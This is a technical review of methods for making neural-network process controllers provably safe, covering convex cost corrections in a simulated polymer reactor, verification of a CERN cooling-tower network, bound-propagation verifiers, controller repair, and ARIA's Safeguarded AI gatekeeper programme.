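e^(5(Q − V))

where Q is the action's estimated value. An action that beats the benchmark by 0.2 counts 2.7 times as much as one that merely equals it.

The test plant is a simulated one-cubic-metre polymer reactor. Every half hour, the controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the polymer chains. The reaction can run away above about 365 K. In the start-up test, the controller must bring the reactor from no polymer to 100 kilograms per cubic metre at 350 K. The "grade down" test moves it from that state to 90 kilograms per cubic metre at 355 K, and the "grade up" test reverses the change. For each test, the researchers recorded 100 runs of 100 hours under conventional PI loops with randomly chosen settings.

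### Moving an action downhill

Durkin and colleagues then correct each action before it reaches the reactor. They train a second network to predict a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and shift the action a short distance in the direction that lowers the cost:

a_new = a − η × (slope of c with respect to a)

Here η sets the step size. With an ordinary network, the cost can have many low points, and moving downhill may end at one that isn't the lowest. The researchers therefore use a partially input-convex network, which is convex in the action. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so no other point is lower than a local minimum.

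Each layer of the network computes

z_next = φ(Wz + Va + r(s))

where z is the previous layer's output and φ is a convex function that never decreases. The weights W may not be negative. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying φ keeps it convex, so the property passes from layer to layer. The state enters through r(s), which has no such restriction, so the bowl can move and change shape as the reactor does. The log-cosh curve from 2003 is itself convex. A bounded derivative network limits how steep the slope can be, while convexity requires the slope never to decrease as the input rises.

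Suppose that in some state the cost is (a − 3)² + 1 and the controller proposes a = 5, where the slope is 4. With a step size of η = 0.1, the action moves to 4.6 and the cost falls from 5 to 3.6. With η = 1.2, the action overshoots the minimum and lands at 0.2, and the cost rises to 8.8. The step must therefore be small enough for the cost to fall, and the researchers had to tune it, although the paper describes the reduction as guaranteed by convexity.

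Their scores set the worst recorded run in each test at 0 and the best at 100:

| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI loops, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the poor controller and hardly changed the good one. In the start-up test, it slightly lowered the average score of implicit Q-learning but raised the score of its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1. The baselines were weak because the PI loops had random settings. Even the best learned controller scored below 100 on average, so an engineer who kept the best recorded PI settings might have done as well. The study does not compare its controllers with predictive control, although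 it cites a polyethylene producer that used predictive control to shorten its grade changes by 25 to 50%. It also calls the upward grade change simpler than the others in one place and the hardest of the three in another.

The comparison between cost networks supports one of the 2003 objections, Turner and Guiver's warning that a good fit does not guarantee good slopes. An ordinary network predicted the cost much better than the convex one, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.73, but corrections based on the convex network lowered the real cost more steadily. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature often had opposite signs. The ordinary network had learned to predict the cost mainly from the state, and its slopes with respect to the actions were weak.

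### A preference rather than a guarantee

The study's title includes the phrase "safe deployment", but the correction is only a learned preference for lower cost. The cost is the distance from the target polymer concentration plus the distance from the target temperature, with no term for the runaway limit. Convexity makes the point with the lowest predicted cost easy to find, but doesn't ensure that it is safe. For example, a reactor at 365 K with its polymer exactly on target is on the verge of running away and has a cost of 15, while one at the target of 350 K with 60 kilograms of polymer instead of 100 is in no immediate danger and has a cost of 40.

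The correction does not predict the next state or block actions that would leave the safe set, as a safety filter would. The learning algorithm's reward included a penalty for runaway, but according to the printed formula it applies only when the temperature is 50 degrees above target, long after a runaway has begun. Durkin and colleagues report that the corrected imitation controller stayed within safe bounds in all 100 upward grade changes. This puts the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for upward changes, where the temperature has to fall and a runaway is less likely.

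In a follow-up three months later, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, try to keep the controller close to its records. At each step, a computer searches for the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ₁ × (distance from the records) − λ₂ × (change from the last action)²

To measure the distance, they train a network to compress and then reconstruct recorded combinations of state and action. The network reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a combination is unlike the recorded data. In a simulated reactor start-up, the method halved the typical temperature error, from about 2.1 degrees with the recorded PI loops to about 1 degree. In a simulated change from light to heavy paper, it tracked ash and moisture better than the recorded loops but tracked the paper's weight slightly worse.

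The distance is only a penalty, and with the reactor's λ₁ of 0.08, one extra unit of predicted value outweighs 12 extra units of distance. The researchers acknowledge that their method "reduces but does not eliminate" the risk of exploiting errors in the value network. Familiar actions can also be dangerous, because the researchers deliberately included runs that came close to unsafe conditions in their records.

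### Which objections still stand

Engineers can now rule out zero and reversed gains by design, provided that they know the correct sign and set the minimum above zero. The problem of gains that are reasonable separately but not together took longer to solve. Limits on individual gains don't prevent it, as Turner and Guiver themselves point out, and their network guarantees a usable inverse for several inputs only if the limits also rule out nearly matching effects. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, bound the whole network F at once:

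μ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ ν‖x − x′‖

The upper limit ν prevents oversensitive outputs, and the lower limit μ ensures that different inputs always produce noticeably different outputs. With μ = 0.5, an output change of size 1 never needs an input change larger than 2. This rules out the earlier example, which needed moves of about 100 in each input. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) sets such limits with two parameters and has a version that restricts only some inputs.

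Wang and colleagues consider convexity too strict for many applications, and they also offer an alternative. They feed the output of a bounded network into a bowl-shaped quadratic function. The result need not be convex, but it still has a single lowest point and no other local minima. Such a network might fit reactor costs better than the convex one did. Convexity remains attractive when the network is used to compute a whole plan. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) uses input-convex networks for predictive control of a simulated reactor at an unstable operating point.

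Slope limits and a penalty on unfamiliar actions only partly solve the problem of extrapolation. The limits keep a prediction within a known range, and the penalty discourages the controller from relying on it, but neither supplies the missing knowledge. The same problem arises when slopes are misleading because the records can't separate one effect from another, as with the simulated drones earlier. Engineers can use chemistry to set the correct sign for the slope, or pay for plant tests.

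Turner and Guiver's complaint about protective software was weaker from the start, because plants put alarms and trips around conventional loops too, and a bounded network in a polymer plant still needs a trip on reactor temperature. They compare a neural network to a driver so erratic that engineers have to restrain it, and one commercial controller, described by Qin and Badgwell, does switch its network off during extrapolation. The 2003 industry paper also called it too expensive to guarantee the safety of an accurate neural network in a factory. That is no longer true for small networks, since software can now prove some properties of a finished network without restricting its shape in advance.

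## The cooling tower at CERN: proving properties of the network itself

A verification program tries to prove a statement about a finished network's outputs for every input in a stated range. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues applied three such programs to a small network for cooling towers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this on a neural network controller written for a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs much industrial equipment.

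### A network that imitates a planner

The towers cool water for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Warm water sprays down through a tower while air rises through it and carries the heat away. The controller sets the fan speed and chooses among three modes. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off and the air rises by itself, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. The controller has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits and use as little energy as possible.

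Model predictive control can make both choices, but it needs more memory and computing power than a PLC can easily provide. The CERN engineers therefore trained a network to imitate a predictive controller. The network has four hidden layers of eight units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The CERN slides *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) show three inputs: two water temperatures and the wet-bulb temperature, which indicates how far evaporation can cool the water.

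The network has apparently never controlled a real tower. The slides describe it as not yet deployed. They are dated July 2023 but list a paper accepted for a 2024 conference, so CERN probably updated them later. In April 2025 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) offered a master's thesis topic, *Case Study*, on proving or disproving the safety of the same network. CERN's 2025 review, by Fink and colleagues, uses the network as an example and reports no deployment.

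### Six properties and three tools

The researchers checked six properties. The times are in seconds, and the first two rows give averages over three modes and four speed ranges:

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode can occur | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Yes |
| The fan speed can fall in each of four ranges | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Yes |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60 to 100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | Not possible | Yes |
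| Ventilation mode continues if all temperatures rise | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Yes |
| No mode receives a negative score | 11 | Not possible | Not possible | No |
| A small change in the inputs does not change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | Not possible | Yes |

PLCverif, which CERN developed, works on the PLC program itself. It translates the code for a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution. This exploration is slow, but PLCverif can find mistakes in the code as well as in the network, and it can compare one control cycle with the next.

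Z3, a general theorem prover from Microsoft, treats the network as a set of equations and conditions. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 32 units have up to 4.3 billion on-off patterns. Most of these cannot occur, but Z3 has to rule them out.

The fastest tool, nnenum, handles only neural networks and has stricter requirements. The researchers had to translate the weights by hand and, because nnenum accepts only one output, split the network in two. The tool therefore could not check the fan speed in ventilation mode, which involves both outputs. They also had to remove the softmax step, which turns the mode scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Removing it doesn't change which mode scores highest, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

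The researchers also tested every combination of inputs, with each temperature rounded to a tenth of a degree. Running all 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations and checking all the properties at once took 288 seconds, while PLCverif took about 12.7 hours in total. If the real controller rounds its inputs in the same way, such a test is as conclusive as a proof. But adding one more measurement with 100 possible values would increase the test time to eight hours, and adding three would increase it to nine years.

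### Good and bad counterexamples

All three tools search for an input that violates a statement. To find out whether the network can choose showering mode, the researchers entered the statement that it never does. They wanted a counterexample, which would give temperatures at which the network chooses showering. They tested the four ranges of fan speed the same way. If a tool had found no counterexample, the network would never have used that mode or speed range.

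A counterexample to the fan's limits in ventilation mode is a fault, because it means the network runs the fan too slowly or too fast. The counterexample for rising temperatures is also a fault, because a tower that needs its fan should still need it when everything gets warmer. The printed check covers only temperatures above one chosen starting point, so even if the network had passed, other starting points would have remained untested.

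Any network that uses more than one mode must switch somewhere, and two nearby inputs on either side of the boundary will give different modes. Checking whether small input changes could change the mode was therefore bound to produce counterexamples. The researchers used these to locate the boundaries, so that an engineer could judge whether they were sensibly placed.

The one property without a counterexample may prove less than it appears to. The check tests for negative scores as a sign that a number in the softmax step has grown too large for the computer. In standard floating-point arithmetic, however, such a number becomes infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives "not a number", which is not less than zero. The check could therefore pass despite an overflow.

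The printed check of the fan's limits also seems to contain a mistake. It lacks the "not" that begins the other checks for forbidden behaviour, so as printed it requires the network always to choose ventilation and always to run the fan outside its permitted range. Any input that leads to another mode or a permitted speed would be a counterexample, but would not reveal a fault. The line also numbers ventilation as mode 0, while the check for rising temperatures appears to number it as mode 2.

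The paper is also inconsistent about which tool found the fault. According to the text, nnenum found it, but the table of results lists this property as one that nnenum cannot check. PLCverif or Z3 probably found it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that they entered the temperatures into a PLC simulator and saw the same problem, so the fault is probably real and the missing "not" is probably a misprint. They have published their code and counterexamples, so it should be possible to settle the question.

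### How bounds pass through a layer

Fast verifiers calculate bounds on each layer's outputs and use them to bound the next layer, instead of testing inputs one by one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), explains how one leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this.

Suppose that x is how far a temperature is from normal, between −1 and 1 degree, and that a network with two units sets the fan speed in per cent:

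h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

fan speed = 60 + 40h₁ − 40h₂

The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on the speed of 60 + 0 − 40 = 20% and an upper bound of 60 + 80 − 0 = 140%. The actual speed always stays between 60% and 100%. The bounds are too wide because the method combines the value of h₁ at one temperature with the value of h₂ at another.

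The verifier gets tighter bounds by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, h₁ equals x + 1 exactly, and h₂ lies between x (with α = 1) and (x + 1)/2. Substituting these lines gives

fan speed ≥ 60 + 40(x + 1) − 20(x + 1) = 60 + 20(x + 1) ≥ 60

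fan speed ≤ 60 + 40(x + 1) − 40x = 100

This proves that the fan stays between 60% and 100% for every temperature in the range, including the infinitely many that no test could cover.

In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines add up, and the bounds may again be too wide. The verifier then splits the input range into smaller pieces and calculates new bounds for each. Splitting also helps the simple method, but inefficiently, since that method would have to cut the warm half of the example into 40 pieces to lower the upper bound to 101%. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It reports that the statement is true, that it has found a counterexample, or that it ran out of time.

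The CERN team tried α,β-CROWN in 2023 but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. According to the tutorial, the tool now supports softmax and can check several outputs together, so it should handle the properties that nnenum could not. It still checks a copy of the network rather than the PLC program, so somebody has to make sure the two match.

### From fan speed to water temperature

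The water can overheat even if the network always keeps the fan within its limits. Suppose that on a humid day the incoming heat warms the water by 0.5 degrees a minute, and the fan at full speed cools it by only 0.4. The network correctly runs the fan at full speed, but the water still warms by 0.1 degrees a minute and reaches a limit three degrees away in half an hour.

None of the six properties includes the water's response. Fink and colleagues distinguish static properties, which relate a network's inputs to its outputs, from properties of the feedback loop, in which each output affects later inputs. If π(x) is the action the network chooses in state x, proving that the plant stays within its limits requires a set of states S, inside those limits, such that

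f(x, π(x), w) is in S for every x in S and every w in W.

This is the safe-set condition from the first section, except that the network's own action has to work.

Reachability analysis tries to establish this by calculation. It starts with a range of states, bounds the network's actions for that range, bounds the states that can follow, and repeats. The invented reactor from earlier sections shows the difficulty. Its temperature, x degrees above 150 °C, follows x⁺ = 1.1x − u + w, with disturbances of up to 0.5 either way. Suppose a controller sets the cooling to

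u = 1 + 0.5(x − 10), but never below 0 or above 2

Near x = 10, substituting this into the first equation gives x⁺ = 0.6x + 4 + w. A reactor that starts within one degree of its 160 °C target therefore stays within 1.25 degrees of it. But if the analysis bounds the temperature and the cooling separately, its bounds include a hot reactor with little cooling, which this controller never allows. The calculated range then grows from 1 degree either side of the target to 2.1 after one minute and 3.8 after two. After seven minutes it includes temperatures above the 175 °C limit, which the real reactor never reaches.

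The straight-line bounds avoid most of this growth because they keep the link between temperature and cooling. They can also produce a guarantee without a time limit. If the reactor starts within 1.3 degrees of 160 °C, after a minute it is within 1.28 degrees. The new range lies inside the old one, so the same calculation applies to every later minute.

The other approach uses a Lyapunov or barrier function, described earlier, as a certificate. Li and colleagues combine the network, the plant's equations and the certificate V in one formula and ask the verifier to prove that, for every state x in a box B,

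either V(x) ≥ ρ, or x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where ρ marks the edge of the certified region and κ is a small positive number. A single check of one time step covers all later steps, and there is a version for bounded disturbances. To find a suitable V, Li and colleagues recommend training it together with the controller and using the verifier's bounds during training. For a simulated drone, this produced a controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

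The tutorial's code examples are small, with one or two state variables, and the network in its reachability example has two layers of 16 units.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the controller may or may not be dangerous. Retraining it can remove one fault and introduce others. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead change only the actions that prevent a proof.

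Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and use one fixed action in each. This makes the controller's part of the analysis exact, so only the plant's motion needs bounds. The method has four steps:

1. It calculates the reachable states forward in time until some of them might become unsafe.
2. It looks for another action there that avoids the danger. If none exists, it goes back one time step and looks for an action that leaves a safe way forward, then goes back another step if necessary.
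3. It combines the changes so that each cell still has only one action, and keeps the new controller close to the old one.
4. It resumes the analysis from the earliest time step that the changes affect.

If the method returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe in the model for the period checked, or indefinitely if the reachable range stops growing. The method can also fail to find a repair.

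Kresse and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | Time for proof and repair | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance from the car ahead | 2 | about 19 seconds | about 150 |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0 to 3,309 |
| Steering a car around obstacles | 4 | 42 seconds | 39 |

The car-following controllers needed repair most. Before repair, the five controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs. Afterwards none crashed, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, which suggests that the repair did not simply make the car brake all the time. Knowing the safe set in advance makes both the proof and the repair much easier. When the researchers supplied the exact boundary beyond which braking comes too late, the work took about two seconds instead of 19.

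The steering controller had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, yet the analysis found a possible collision after three time steps. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the runs had missed a rare danger or the bounds were too wide, but changing 39 of the grid's 40,000 cells was enough for a safety proof.

None of the three tasks is a chemical process. The simulated vehicles follow known equations without random disturbances, and the controllers receive the exact state. The Tennessee Eastman plant has 50 state variables, while ReachECO's largest tasks have four. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

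### ARIA's gatekeeper

The most ambitious plan for this kind of guarantee came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals in a £59 million programme, describes a "gatekeeper" that would monitor other AI systems and keep their behaviour safe. The gatekeeper would contain a formal model of the system to be controlled and a precise specification of what counts as safe. Machine learning components would propose ways of operating the system and produce guarantees that others could verify.

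For a polymer reactor, the model would include the reaction, the cooling and the range of disturbances, and the specification would include the temperature limit. An AI system would design a controller and write a proof that it meets the specification in the model. A much simpler program would check the proof, and the controller would run only if the proof passed, so nobody would need to understand or trust the AI system.

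The call listed "industrial (e.g. chemical) process operations" among the possible applications, along with water treatment and bioreactors for vaccines. Applications had to rest on settled science, be predictable in principle and already have some form of control for comparison. ARIA hoped an operator would be using such a system by 2028. It planned to spend £5.4 million on about ten pilot projects and more than £8 million on a few larger ones.

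ARIA changed direction before that second round. ARIA (2025) had offered a single organisation £18 million to run the programme's machine learning research, with applications due by 1 October. On 28 November, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its tools. It would instead expand the tools, because general AI systems had improved faster than expected and could use them. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists the machine learning part as cancelled.

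ARIA then moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity and cancelled the planned second call for physical systems, according to its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing pilot projects were to run to their scheduled end, with possible extensions for a few. Nora Ammann replaced David Dalrymple as director, and ARIA published a revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann describes the original aim as showing that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme page still lists electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible demonstrations, but no longer lists chemical processes.

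ARIA attributes its decision to the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity. It does not report that the gatekeeper failed in a physical plant, so the decision is weak evidence against the idea. But ARIA will not fund the larger projects that might have tested the gatekeeper in such a plant.

The new subject is also easier in one important respect, because a proof about a program can refer to the program's own text, while a proof about a reactor has to refer to equations that somebody chose to represent it. The 2024 call noted that software needs no separate model of the world, and it left out verified software because people already considered it possible and valuable.

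### What cheaper proofs change

By 2026, AI had made formal proofs much easier to write. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs that would be impractical without AI. Kresse and colleagues used AI tools to help write their proofs and code. They also used AI to derive the first version of their bounds on the vehicles' motion, which they then checked themselves.

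Making proofs easier to produce could remove several of the obstacles at CERN. An AI system could translate the network for each verifier and prove that the translation matches the PLC program. It could also propose many candidate certificates, since the verifier will reject the invalid ones. A company could require a new proof every time it retrains a controller, which would suit products that retrain continuously, such as Gigaton's kiln software.

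The specification must still express what people want. If the working code had also lacked the "not" that was missing from CERN's fan check, a tool would have processed the wrong statement as efficiently as the right one. Fink and colleagues describe a process in which a safety engineer sets the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete and a specialist in formal methods translates it for the tool. They warn that the three use different technical languages and often misunderstand one another. The specification must also require a minimum level of production, or a controller that keeps the plant shut down will pass.

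The plant model is harder to check because the plant changes. Suppose fouling in the hypothetical reactor cuts its cooling to 80% of what the controller commands. The proof that the temperature stays within 1.25 degrees of 160 °C is still correct for the clean reactor, but in the fouled one the worst disturbance could push the temperature from 160 °C to above 175 °C in 34 minutes.

A simple monitor could catch this by comparing each reading with the model's prediction. From 160 °C, the model predicts at most 160.5 °C a minute later, but the fouled reactor would reach 160.7 °C under the worst disturbance. The monitor could then switch to a fallback controller or trip the reactor while it was still far below its limit. The monitor might miss a steady disturbance of 0.3 degrees or less in the first minute, but the weakened cooling could still counteract it.
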